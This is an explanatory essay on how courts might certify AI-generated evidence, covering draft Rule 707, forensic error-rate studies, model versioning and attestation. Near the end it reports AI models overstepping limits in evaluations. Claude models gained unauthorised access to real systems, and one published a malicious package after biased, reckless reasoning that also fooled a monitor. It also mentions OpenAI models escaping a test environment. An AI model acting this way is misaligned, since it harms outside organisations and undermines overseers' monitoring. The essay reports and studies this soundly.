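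A witness quoted in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) wanted the committee to write standards specifically for machines, so that judges would not have to translate language meant for human experts. Capra objected that an expert who relied on AI would then have to meet two different standards. The objection is fair, although the questions in the redraft's note are already largely specific to machines.

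The hardest disagreement was over whether AI evidence should always need an expert. Supporters want someone to answer for the system. Opponents say unbiased validation tests can show that a system is reliable, and that future systems might even validate themselves. If nobody can explain a model's reasoning, an expert would have to rely largely on those same tests and may add less than it seems. But someone still has to decide whether the test cases resemble the case before the court. A judge can question an expert about that if the validation report doesn't cover it, which it may not.

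Even under the redraft, once a judge had admitted AI output, a jury could see it without an expert testifying. LCJ, a group that represents companies and defence lawyers in civil litigation, asks in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* whether anyone can meaningfully test such evidence at trial. The redraft's note acknowledges the difficulty and suggests that opponents could introduce contrary data or their own experts, and that judges could warn juries not to assume that a machine's output is reliable. A defendant with little money would benefit more from the warning than from the right to hire an expert.

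### The October 2026 meeting

In May 2026 the committee decided to put the redraft before technical experts and practising lawyers in the autumn instead of publishing it again. It planned to discuss the redraft together with draft Rule 901(c), which covers deepfakes, or evidence fabricated with generative AI. Under that draft, if an opponent produced enough evidence for a reasonable person to find fabrication, the party offering the item would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic. This would apply to certified records too, so a certificate that met only the usual low standard would no longer be enough. The need for the rule is uncertain, since only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey had dealt with a deepfake challenge.

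The committee scheduled the meeting for 15 October in Boston. The next day, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported warnings from OpenAI and Meta that deepfakes could cause trouble for the courts. It is unclear whether the committee voted on Rule 707. That autumn, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project. The reasons included the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI.

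So the project had stalled, though officials had apparently not yet abandoned it. Before Rule 707 could take effect, the committee would need approval from the Standing Committee, to which it reports, to publish the redraft for new comments. The Texas essay puts the earliest possible effective date at December 2029.

### A certificate offered alone

Until then, a prosecutor could try to introduce the bank agent's report with little more than notice and a certificate from the bank's technical manager. The customer's lawyer could object that the agent was unreliable, and the judge might demand an expert. But the lawyer would have to know enough to object, and current law does not clearly require the judge to apply Rule 702.

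Under the redraft, the same certificate would only authenticate the report. The redraft's note states that a certificate under Rule 902(13) is not enough when the output is equivalent to expert testimony. The prosecutor would have to show that the agent's method was more likely than not reliable, and that the agent had applied it reliably to this customer. A sworn statement that the agent "produces an accurate result" could not show this without supporting evidence.

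A written statement might still be enough if an expert signed it. The redraft requires a party to "provide" an expert, which Roth takes to mean that the expert would not always have to testify, since courts already accept experts' affidavits in admissibility hearings. The prosecutor could perhaps submit a sworn report from an expert who had studied the agent's training and test results. In exceptional circumstances, a judge might accept convincing validation studies without an expert.

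The bank's test on 2,000 innocent customers would be only a partial answer. It measured how often the agent wrongly flagged them. The report also states why this customer split the deposits, and the test did not measure how often the agent is right about motive.

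## What courts ask of forensic methods

Proposed Rule 707 would apply the federal courts' reliability test for expert witnesses to AI output. Judges have used versions of that test since 1993, often to assess human skills such as comparing fingerprints. Scientists have measured how often people make errors in some of those skills. Their studies are a good guide to the evidence that should support a sworn claim about an AI system's accuracy, although courts have often accepted forensic methods on much less evidence.

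### Daubert and Rule 702

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court made trial judges responsible for checking scientific evidence before a jury hears it. Abebe, Hardt and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software*, quote the factors that the Court encouraged judges to consider. In practice, a judge would ask:

- Can anyone test the method, and has anyone done so? For a comparison method, this means running it on cases with known answers.
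- Have other scientists reviewed the method, and has a journal published it? An internal report from the vendor would not count for much.
- What is the known or potential error rate?
- Do written standards control how people use the method? A fingerprint laboratory might set the number of matching features that an examiner needs.
- Do scientists in the relevant field widely accept the method?

Judges can weigh these factors as they see fit. Some states instead follow the older *Frye* test, which asks only about general acceptance.

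*Rule 702. Testimony by Expert Witnesses* (2023), in the Federal Rules of Evidence, requires that the expert's knowledge help the jury, that the testimony rest on sufficient facts or data, and that the expert's methods be reliable and reliably applied. For the bank agent, sufficient data would include a complete account history. Reliable application would mean, among other things, that the bank ran the version it had tested.

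One of two changes to the rule in December 2023 was to state that the party offering the expert must show that each condition is "more likely than not" met. Capra (2024), in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, explains that this was already the standard, but many courts were leaving weak data and misapplied methods for the jury to weigh.

The other change aimed to curb exaggeration. The rule used to require that the expert had reliably applied the method, and now requires that the expert's opinion reflect a reliable application. Capra had wanted an outright ban on overstatement, and gave the rules committee a digest in which about 25% of reported federal criminal cases contained overstatement by a forensic expert. The Department of Justice opposed the ban, and some committee members feared endless arguments over words such as "definitely". The committee also rejected a special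 rule for forensic experts (likewise numbered 707), partly because nobody had defined "forensic".

The committee's note to the amended rule is more specific than the rule. It says that forensic experts should avoid claiming absolute certainty if their method is subjective, and that judges should, where possible, receive an estimate of the method's error rate. By that standard, a certificate that calls a system "accurate" without giving a figure is inadequate.

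### Whether a method works, and whether someone used it properly

Two of Rule 702's conditions correspond to a distinction in *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). PCAST, a group of leading scientists and engineers, reviewed methods for deciding whether a crime scene sample came from a particular person or object.

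A method has foundational validity if studies have shown that it is repeatable, reproducible and accurate. It is repeatable if an examiner who sees the same samples again reaches the same answer, and reproducible if other examiners reach it too. The studies must measure the method's accuracy under conditions like those of its intended use, and more than one group must carry them out.

Validity as applied concerns the case in court. The examiner must have shown in tests that they can use the method, must have used it properly in this case, and must keep notes that others can check. They must also report the error rate from the foundational studies, show that the samples in those studies resemble the ones in the case, and claim no more than the studies support.

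Some methods, such as DNA analysis of a sample from one person, consist of steps that scientists can measure separately. Others depend on an examiner's judgement, and PCAST would accept only "black-box" studies of those. In a black-box study, researchers give many examiners samples whose source the researchers know and record the answers without asking how the examiners reached them. The same approach suits the bank's agent, which has no written rule to inspect.

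The bank's test on 2,000 innocent customers is a small black-box study that provides evidence of foundational validity. PCAST would probably find it insufficient because the bank ran it alone and has an interest in the result. The bank's log for the night of the report is evidence of validity as applied, but clean logs, however many there are, could not replace a study of foundational validity.

### Fingerprints

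PCAST found only two properly designed studies of how accurate fingerprint examiners are. The FBI Laboratory and its collaborators published the first in 2011. They assembled 744 pairs of prints, each with one print like those found at crime scenes and one clean print from a known person. In 224 pairs, the two prints came from different people. To make those pairs difficult, the researchers searched a database of 58 million fingerprints for close lookalikes. Each of 169 examiners then judged 100 pairs, calling each an identification, an exclusion or inconclusive.

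The examiners gave 3,628 definite answers on the pairs that didn't match, and six of these, or 1 in 604, were false identifications. PCAST would tell a jury that the rate could be as high as 1 in 306. That figure is the upper 95% confidence bound, roughly the highest rate consistent with the data, and PCAST prefers it because the main danger is that a jury will underestimate the risk of error.

The second study, by the Miami-Dade police, had a much worse result. Examiners made 42 false identifications in 995 definite answers, or 1 in 24, with an upper bound of 1 in 18. The researchers had not sought out lookalike prints, which should have made this test easier. They thought 35 of the 42 mistakes were clerical, and without those the upper bound falls to 1 in 73. PCAST refused to leave them out, because researchers should not discard errors after seeing the results. This seems right, since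 a clerical error in real casework could also put the wrong person on trial.

PCAST accepted fingerprint comparison as foundationally valid, with a false-positive rate that is probably higher than jurors expect. The bounds on that rate from two studies differ by a factor of seventeen, so an expert who gives "the error rate of fingerprint analysis" should also say which study the figure came from.

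### Firearms and the inconclusive answer

Firearms examiners compare the marks that a gun leaves on bullets and cartridge cases. In four early studies, every questioned sample had a matching gun in the test set, so an examiner could succeed by picking the closest match. The examiners gave 10,230 answers and made two false matches.

The Ames Laboratory, a US national laboratory, removed that advantage in a 2014 study. Each of 218 examiners made 15 separate comparisons, and the right gun was often absent. The false-positive rate among definite answers rose to 1 in 66, with an upper bound of 1 in 46. Five examiners made 20 of the 22 false matches. PCAST concluded that firearms analysis fell short of foundational validity because nobody had yet repeated such a study.

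Ames and the FBI have since measured error rates for firearm comparisons. In *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons Part 1*, Chumbley, Morris and colleagues (2021) had 173 examiners make 8,640 comparisons, using guns and ammunition chosen to make the task difficult. They estimated false-positive rates of 0.656% for bullets (95% interval 0.305% to 1.42%) and 0.933% for cartridge cases (0.548% to 1.57%).

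Those rates depend heavily on how the researchers treated inconclusive answers. For pairs of bullets from different guns, examiners gave 20 false matches, 961 correct eliminations and 1,861 inconclusive answers. Chumbley and colleagues kept the inconclusives in the total without counting them as errors. PCAST leaves them out, because a prosecutor will normally use only a definite match in court. Someone stricter could count them as errors, since the correct answer was "different guns". The table applies each choice to the raw counts.

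| Comparisons of samples from different guns | Inconclusives in the total, not errors | Inconclusives left out | Inconclusives counted as errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ames Laboratory 2014, cartridge cases | 1.0% | 1.5% | 35% |
| Chumbley and colleagues, bullets | 0.7% | 2.0% | 66% |
| Chumbley and colleagues, cartridge cases | 0.9% | 1.9% | 51% |

Counting every inconclusive as an error is too harsh, because some samples don't carry enough marks for anyone to decide. If inconclusives stay in the total but don't count as errors, though, an examiner could lower their error rate by refusing to answer hard questions. PCAST's figure is the most useful of the three for a defendant facing a definite match. However, a report should also give the share of inconclusives, because an inconclusive answer can deprive an innocent person of an elimination. An AI system that may answer "unsure" raises the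 same problem, so its certificate would need to say how the testers counted those answers.

*Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022) suggests that high error rates in ballistics partly explain why the treatment of inconclusives changed. It also criticises researchers who assume that a good test design lets them state an error rate for a whole discipline. Chumbley and colleagues relied on volunteers, some of whom dropped out when they saw the workload, and careful examiners may have been more likely to stay. Six examiners made 33 of the 112 definite errors in the study, so replacing a few volunteers could have changed the result noticeably.

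In *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons*, the statisticians Cuellar, Vanderplas, Luby and colleagues (2024) found flaws in the design or analysis of every black-box study they reviewed, and concluded that the studies cannot establish whether firearms comparison is valid. Chin, Growns and colleagues, in *Towards cumulative forensic science*, question whether such flaws make a study useless for anything but planning the next one. A newer experiment on cartridge cases, by Guyll and colleagues in 2023, has not settled the question of validity. Rosenblum, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *Misuse of statistical method results in highly biased interpretation of forensic evidence*, object to how its data were interpreted.

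Chumbley and colleagues suggest that their error rates may be an upper limit for casework, because their samples were unusually hard and they asked examiners to skip their laboratories' normal peer review. But PCAST warns that fingerprint errors could be more common in casework, where examiners may learn facts about the suspect that bias them. Neither effect is quantified, so nobody could safely swear that the error rate in casework is lower or higher than in the studies.

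### Software that interprets mixed DNA

The closest precedent for certifying a complex AI system is probabilistic genotyping, software that interprets DNA from several people mixed together. The program calculates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the mixture if the defendant contributed to it, divided by the probability of seeing it if an unrelated person did instead. A ratio of 1,000 means that the mixture is a thousand times more probable if the defendant contributed than if an unrelated person did, not that the defendant is a thousand times more likely to be guilty than innocent.

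Abebe and colleagues write that the developer of STRmix, one such program, has reported its use in more than 220,000 cases. They also describe a prominent 2016 case in which two leading programs produced different conclusions about the same sample. More than twenty factors affect how well these programs work, including the number of contributors, the amount of DNA and whether any contributors are related.

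*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) explains that the developer first validates the software, and each laboratory must then validate it again before using it in casework. The laboratory's study sets an operational range, meaning the kinds of sample on which the laboratory has shown that the software performs acceptably. Courts have excluded results because the sample was outside that range. In 2016, PCAST similarly accepted some programs only for mixtures of three people in which the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA.

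A certificate for an AI system would be much more useful if it stated an operational range. The bank's signatory could state that the agent was tested on personal accounts with up to 200 transactions a month, and a court could then exclude a report on a busy restaurant's account. This range is harder to define for a language model because nobody has a list of the factors that affect its accuracy.

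Validation studies have often lacked independence. The chief executive of the company that makes the program TrueAllele co-authored seven of eight validation studies of it, and the eighth includes thanks to him and two employees for their help. Abebe and colleagues report that some vendors refuse research licences to independent academics while telling judges that scientists have peer-reviewed their tools.

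Defendants have also fought to see the source code, the instructions that programmers wrote. In *State v. Pickett*, a New Jersey appeals court ruled in 2021 that the defence could examine TrueAllele's code under a protective order, which limits what the examiners may reveal. The terms of access also matter. Abebe and colleagues describe a TrueAllele case in which the vendor first offered the code only on a read-only iPad, with pen and paper for notes. The defence got better terms after a coalition of lawyers from across the country became involved, but most defendants could not arrange such help.

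Reading the code can reveal programming mistakes, and PCAST lists correct implementation as something scientists must check separately from the method. But code alone cannot show how often the program is wrong, so Abebe and colleagues want the defence to be able to run the program too. Running it is even more important for a trained model, whose code reveals little about how it behaves.

### Testing by the defence

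Abebe and colleagues propose a procedure for such tests, called robust adversarial testing. They start from a limitation of all validation studies, which is that average accuracy over many cases doesn't guarantee a correct result in any one case. A program that is right on 99% of DNA mixtures and always wrong on the remaining 1% would do very well in a study, but it would give the wrong result for every defendant whose case involved one of those mixtures.

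In their notation, A is the tool and Q is a distribution of test cases, such as two-person mixtures with 100 to 200 picograms of DNA. The function check(A, Q) returns "pass" if the tool performs acceptably on Q, and "fail" otherwise. The defence chooses what counts as acceptable and a family F of such distributions, each sharing some features with the defendant's case. The tool passes only if check(A, Q) returns "pass" for every Q in F. It also fails if there are too few test cases of some kind to measure its performance with confidence.

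Suppose the agent wrongly flagged 60 of the bank's 2,000 innocent test customers. The bank could truthfully certify an error rate of 3%. But if 40 of those 2,000 were market traders and the agent flagged 20 of them, a lawyer whose client runs a market stall would include market traders in F and find an error rate of 50%.

The defence could abuse this freedom by choosing only cases on which the tool is known to fail. The rule that evidence must be relevant gives the prosecution some protection, but Abebe and colleagues admit that their framework does not settle disputes about these choices. The framework also needs data, and they suggest pooling the samples from existing validation studies. This is feasible for DNA because laboratories have published hundreds of mixtures. A bank could not publish its customers' accounts so easily, but a court could order it to run the tests the defence requests.

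Most defence lawyers would need an expert to do any of this, and it is unclear how far poor defendants have a right to one. Abebe and colleagues recommend that public defenders hire technical staff and that academics prepare ready-made testing tools and affidavits about each program's known faults. Such an affidavit would be useful to read alongside a certificate of proper functioning.

### Checks on laboratories and examiners

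Laboratories also use routine checks to catch mistakes in individual cases. Accreditation means that an outside body has confirmed that a laboratory follows proper procedures. In the United Kingdom, the Forensic Science Regulator's 2023 code requires laboratories to show that their methods are valid and to keep technical records that let another competent person reproduce the work, according to *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials* (Singh and Devi, 2026). An accredited laboratory could still correctly follow a method that doesn't work, and PCAST insists that accreditation, certification and professional experience can never replace studies of whether the method works.

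Proficiency tests measure individual examiners. The FBI requires them twice a year for DNA analysts in laboratories that use its national database. PCAST wanted the tests to be harder, and wanted laboratories to publish them afterwards. It also wanted laboratories to hide them in ordinary casework, because people tend to be more careful when they know they are being tested.

A second examiner can also repeat the work. In many fingerprint laboratories, the second examiner checks only identifications and therefore knows what the first one decided. The danger of this became obvious after the 2004 Madrid train bombings, when an FBI examiner was wrongly "100 percent certain" that a print belonged to Brandon Mayfield, an American in Oregon. Examiners had started to see features in the crime-scene print that were really in Mayfield's. For the cases it considers riskiest, the FBI now uses blind verification,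 in which the second examiner doesn't know the first result.

Blind checks would probably catch many errors. In the FBI's 2011 study, five of the six false identifications were on pairs of prints that most other examiners correctly excluded. The Department of Justice suggested multiplying the two examiners' error rates, which would turn an error rate of 1 in 604 into about 1 in 365,000. PCAST rejected this because a print that misleads one examiner may well mislead another, and nobody has measured how often that happens. This objection would be stronger if the bank used a second copy of the same model to check the agent's reports, since both copies would share any tendencies learned in training.

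Finally, the expert should state how uncertain the conclusion is. The Department of Justice forbids its forensic experts to claim a zero error rate, but lets them report a "source identification". Capra heard four explanations of how this differs from a "match", but still could not see the difference and doubted that jurors would.

### An AI method under the same tests

*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, 2026) applied the *Daubert* factors to watermarks, statistical patterns that a language model leaves in its text so that a detector can recognise the text later. The paper tested three methods, KGW, Unigram and an open-source version of Google's SynthID-Text, on 30 watermarked texts each.

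| | KGW | Unigram | SynthID-Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarked texts that the detector missed | 21 of 30 (70%) | 25 of 30 (83%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Paraphrases of detected texts that lost the watermark | 100 of 100 | 41 of 41 | 58 of 59 |
| Unwatermarked texts wrongly flagged | 0 of 237 | 0 of 237 | 10 of 184 (5.4%) |

The researchers concluded that all three methods meet the factors on testing and peer review, fail those on error rates and standards, and partly meet the one on acceptance. The SynthID detector was especially unstable. Moving its decision threshold by 10% changed 93.6% of its classifications.

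Those numbers come from a narrow test. Each text was only 50 tokens long, a few dozen words, which gives a detector little text to analyze. The 100 paraphrases for KGW all came from the nine texts its detector had found, so they are far from 100 independent trials. Google's production system may also perform differently from the open-source version.

Tamim and Khan emphasise the paraphrasing result, and imagine a defence lawyer who rewords a text until the watermark disappears. That would show that people can evade detection, but not that the original detection was wrong. The false positive rate should matter more to someone accused of passing off AI text as their own. The SynthID detector flagged 5.4% of unwatermarked texts (95% interval 3.0% to 9.7%).

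The study also shows the danger of turning such tests into a score. Tamim and Khan rated each method out of 60, with 40 as the threshold for conditional readiness. Unigram scored exactly 40 even though its detector missed more watermarked texts than either of the others.

### How courts apply the tests

Courts have regularly admitted methods that would fail these standards. In 2006, a federal appeals court found no fault with testimony that footwear impression identification had a zero error rate. Ten years later, PCAST found no suitable study to support matching a print to a particular shoe by its identifying marks. In 2013, a federal judge in Puerto Rico let a ballistics expert claim 100% certainty, citing a tradition of allowing "the unfettered testimony of qualified ballistics experts".

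When the FBI and the Department of Justice reviewed old testimony about microscopic hair comparison, their first results showed scientifically invalid statements in more than 95% of the cases where examiners had testified against a defendant at trial. In an earlier FBI study, DNA tests contradicted 9 of 80 hair matches.

Jurors start with badly mistaken beliefs about the reliability of forensic methods. PCAST cites a study in which mock jurors put the false-positive rate for fingerprints at 1 in 5.5 million. A lawyer can correct that belief only if someone has measured the real rate and the lawyer knows about it. This weakens one defence of lenient admission, supported by language in *Daubert*, that jurors can discount weak evidence after hearing cross-examination.

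Precedent is another obstacle. Capra acknowledges that most courts have followed their earlier decisions despite the PCAST report and a similarly critical 2009 report from the National Academy of Sciences. The 2023 amendment states that many of those decisions applied the rule wrongly, but it does not name any. Capra suggests that if courts keep relying on those decisions, the next amendment may have to list and overrule them.

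## What can be certified about the version and the conditions of use

An error rate applies only to the system that was tested. Before the bank's officer can swear that the review agent wrongly flags 3% of innocent customers, she or he must know that the same agent wrote the report of 3 March and that it was working in conditions like those of the test. Good records can settle most of the first point, but the second is harder to establish. In 2026, for example, the AI developer Anthropic discovered that some of its safety tests had been connected to the internet when everyone involved thought they were sealed off.

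### What has to be fixed

The obvious thing to identify is the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the network. But the agent could behave differently in June than in March with exactly the same weights, so the certificate also has to fix:

- the instructions, including any that the supplier adds
- the tools and data the agent can reach, and its permissions (reading an account is different from freezing it)
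- the sampling settings, which control how much chance enters the choice of each word, and any setting for how long the model reasons
- the safeguards, such as filters that block certain outputs or actions
- the surrounding software, which assembles the model's input and turns its output into actions.

Anthropic saw how much these other items matter in spring 2026, when users complained that its programming agent, Claude Code, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product around the model. Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort. A bug kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning in sessions that had once been idle for over an hour. A new instruction told the model to keep its final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. The instruction passed several weeks of internal testing, and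 engineers found a 3% drop on one test only when they later ran a broader set. An engineer who relied on the first round of tests could have honestly certified that the instruction was harmless, and the certificate would have been wrong.

Some conditions cannot be fixed. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes the layers at which an agent's behaviour can vary and points out that no software setting can stop a database row or a web page from changing. The operator can only record what the agent received. The bank should therefore keep the account history as the agent read it on 3 March, since a later correction to one deposit would leave the court examining a different input.

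### Tying the running system to the tested one

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Identical files have the same hash, and changing a single byte of a file changes its hash. If the tester recorded the hash of the model files in January and the same hash appears in the bank's log in March, the files were the same.

However, the bank could have the right file on its disk and run another one. Hardware attestation closes that gap by having a chip report what it is running. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that works roughly as follows:

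1. A processor sets up an enclave, a sealed area that even the owner of the machine cannot look into or alter. It calculates a hash of the program it has loaded there.
2. The developer sends in the model, and the tester sends in the test program and test cases, all encrypted. Neither sees the other's material. The enclave calculates a hash of each.
3. The enclave runs the test. The chip signs a statement that links the hashes to the result, using a secret key that nobody can extract, and the statement goes into a public log.
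4. When the model goes into service, a second enclave loads it, compares its hash with the log, and refuses to run if they differ.
5. For every answer, the chip signs a further statement that links the model, the question, the answer and the test result. Anyone can check the signature with the chip vendor's public key.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such a record in court after an accident to prove which model was driving and that it had been through the audit. A bank could do the same for a report on a customer. The record would be much better evidence of the version than an employee's memory fourteen months later.

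The prototype was slow, though. It ran a small model on ordinary processors at about 1.8 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a graphics processor, the kind of chip that normally runs these models. The cost was $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of 12 cents. Schnabl and colleagues expect secure graphics processors could bring the overhead down to about five times. They also had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave. The compressed version answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a general knowledge test, while the full version answered 58.9% correctly in a somewhat different set-up. Their protocol lets a developer test the compressed version and deploy the full one. The hashes can prove that the compressed version came from the full one, but people must still judge whether testing the compressed version gives good enough evidence about the full one.

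All of this depends on trusting the chip's vendor, and researchers have found ways to attack such enclaves. The signature is also not evidence of quality, since a model with very poor test results would receive an equally valid one.

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe a system that proves an agent's answer passed through a particular published safeguard. They tried altering the safeguard's code, the signed statement and the answer, 210 times in all, and the check caught every attempt. But the proof doesn't show how well the safeguard works. One that they used, a filter for harmful content, detected only 54% of unsafe messages in their test, and the other 46% would have come with a valid proof that the filter had run. The proof also didn't cover the language model, which ran on its supplier's servers outside the enclave.

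The bank may also be unable to calculate a hash of the weights, if the supplier runs the model and the bank only sends it requests. Researchers have tried to detect from outside whether a supplier has swapped in a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) considers a supplier that does so for only a small share of requests, which saves money while leaving most answers untouched. Honest suppliers also run the same model in different ways, so a difference in the text doesn't prove a swap. The paper counts a test as valid only if it accuses any honest supplier at most 10% of the time. That may be a reasonable standard for research, but it is a weak basis for a sworn accusation. A test over many requests also could not show which model wrote one particular report. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) adds that a dishonest supplier might recognise the test questions and answer those with the genuine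 model. For a hosted model, the bank therefore needs either an attestation or a signed statement from the supplier, and it should name the supplier as its source.

### Outputs that nobody can repeat exactly

The customer's lawyer might ask the bank to run the agent again on the same account. A milder report would not show that the bank had changed the system, because the agent's reports vary from run to run.

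Even if an operator sets a model to always choose the highest-scoring word, its outputs on the same input may differ. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this to the way servers process requests in batches. The size of a batch depends on how busy the server is, and it can change the order in which the chip adds up numbers. Because computers round, the order can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. When two words have almost the same score, a rounding difference can determine which one the model chooses, and everything after that word may change.

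In one of the laboratory's experiments, 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different outputs, all identical for the first 102 tokens, according to *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the batch size, GPU count or GPU version could significantly alter a model's responses, and sometimes its accuracy. So testing a model on one kind of server does not fully test the same weights on another.

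Exact repetition is possible, but it takes more computing capacity. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes how Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the output. A small model then gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs, but the server's throughput fell by about 61.5%. A bank could perhaps accept that reduction for reports it expects to use as evidence. Otherwise the signatory should certify only that the attached report is the original output and that the bank has kept the input, without suggesting that the report can be reproduced. Repeated runs would still be useful to the defence, since the court should know if, for example, 90 out of 100 new reports on the same account contained no accusation.

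### Updates, and when a certificate should lapse

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that cloud providers may replace a model with a newer version under the same name without telling anyone. A certificate that identifies the system only by its product name could therefore become false without the signatory doing anything.

Engineers have proposed two remedies. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao argues that certification that takes years cannot keep up with teams that deploy new models every week. Zhao would attach each safety claim to the hash of a specific file, along with the measure, the value, the test logs and the context in which the claim holds. Software would then block any deployment that lacked the required claims. In *Towards a Secure Framework for Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Elahi, Liu and colleagues (2025) want regulators to re-examine high-risk systems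 repeatedly after deployment, at random times and with disguised test inputs, and compare the scores with those from before deployment.

Each proposal covers something the other could miss. Hashes catch a change in the files but not a change in the world, such as criminals adopting a new way of splitting deposits. Repeated tests can catch both, but only if the tests are sensitive enough, and the word-limit instruction in Claude Code shows how easily a harmful change can pass. A certificate could use both ideas by stating that it lapses when:

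- the hash of the model files, instructions or software changes, or the supplier will not confirm that a hosted model is the same
- somebody adds a tool or permission, changes a default setting or turns off a safeguard
- the agent starts to receive a kind of account outside the tested range
- a new test or an incident contradicts anything in the certificate
- a fixed date arrives, in case something has changed that nobody was watching.

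Even correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions would invalidate the certificate until the bank had rerun its tests. This would be strict, but people are poor judges of which changes are trivial, and an automated retest is a small burden compared with a wrongful prosecution.

How much expiry matters depends on who receives the certificate. A regulator wants assurance about next month, so the certificate has to lapse when the system changes. A court wants to know whether the system was working properly on a past date, such as 3 March, so the signatory would state that none of the listed events had occurred between the test and that date. Later updates would not make this statement untrue, but it could become impossible to check if the supplier had since deleted the old model.

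### When the conditions of a test differ from those of use

Even an identical system can behave differently when its conditions of use change, and the kind of account is only one of those conditions. Trained investigators might have written the test requests, while junior staff write the real ones. The test version might have used a closed copy of the database, while the deployed agent can also search the web for a customer's name and be misled by what it finds. If the test ran with a filter that the bank later removed because it slowed the agent down, the error rate was measured with help that the agent no longer has.

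For most of these conditions, somebody has to check what was true during the test. Anthropic's experience shows that a document describing how the test was supposed to run is weaker evidence.

### Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude models could have obtained internet access. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a model gained unauthorised access to real systems in six of those runs, and that the systems belonged to three organisations.

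In the tests, a model receives a fictional scenario and has to retrieve a hidden piece of information from another machine. The prompt told Claude that the environment was a simulation and that it had no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet. Irregular, the company that built the tests, said in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that access had been "unintentionally made available". Neither Irregular nor Anthropic had known that the machines were connected.

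If an Anthropic manager had signed a certificate that June stating that the tests ran without internet access, the statement would have been false, though not perjury, because the manager would have believed it. The belief had a poor basis. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now wants the configuration verified before every evaluation, and has asked outside testers to do the same. It also wants prompts to give boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment, since an instruction still makes sense when the network is open by mistake.

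In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a set of runs with internet access that its July review had missed. One contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this wider scan found the same four incidents, across seven runs, and nothing else as severe.

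That is reassuring, but the reviewer was a Claude model judging transcripts of Claude models. When Anthropic tested one of its monitoring systems on the worst incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. The wide scan did catch that incident, so it was evidently better than this monitor, but a similar weakness could have caused it to miss others.

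### From operational failure to misaligned behaviour

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around the model. On this account, the models attacked real systems because they received false information and treated it as true. The main evidence was the models' written reasoning, which often described the internet as a simulation.

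By September the company had changed its mind. It said the models had shown two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, which means interpreting the evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness in pursuing the task.

The most important experiment concerned Claude Mythos 5, which had published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Researchers cut the transcript of the incident shortly before the model committed to this plan, edited the evidence, and let the model continue many times. In about 11% of unedited replays, the model said that the target might be real. When the researchers added signs that the target was real, this rose to 88%. Yet the model acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays either way. If a sincere belief that it was in a simulation had been driving its behaviour, weakening that belief should have changed how often it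 did this.

A second result supports the same conclusion. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately, without the history. The copies classified 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system, whereas the model's output during the incident had clearly done so about 1% of the time.

These experiments are weakened by the fact that another model generated the outside systems' responses in the longer replays, and AI graders classified most of the results. Anthropic says it is less certain of replays than of the models' written reasoning, although it trusts comparisons between conditions more than absolute figures. Still, the September explanation is better supported than the July one, which relied on the models' account of their own beliefs, taken more or less at face value.

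The false statement about internet access still mattered. When researchers inserted a line stating that a machine was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued with the upload by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do it. An accurate description of the conditions might therefore have prevented this incident. But it would not have been a complete safeguard, because in a separate test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 had internet access by design and still took unauthorised actions.

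In testing, the models also ran without the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's public products, as is normal when testers want to measure what a model can do. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its public models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. That finding is relevant to a certificate for the public product, but the unfiltered behaviour is the relevant evidence for a customer who has the filters reduced or removed.

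### Why six in 141,006 is not a rate

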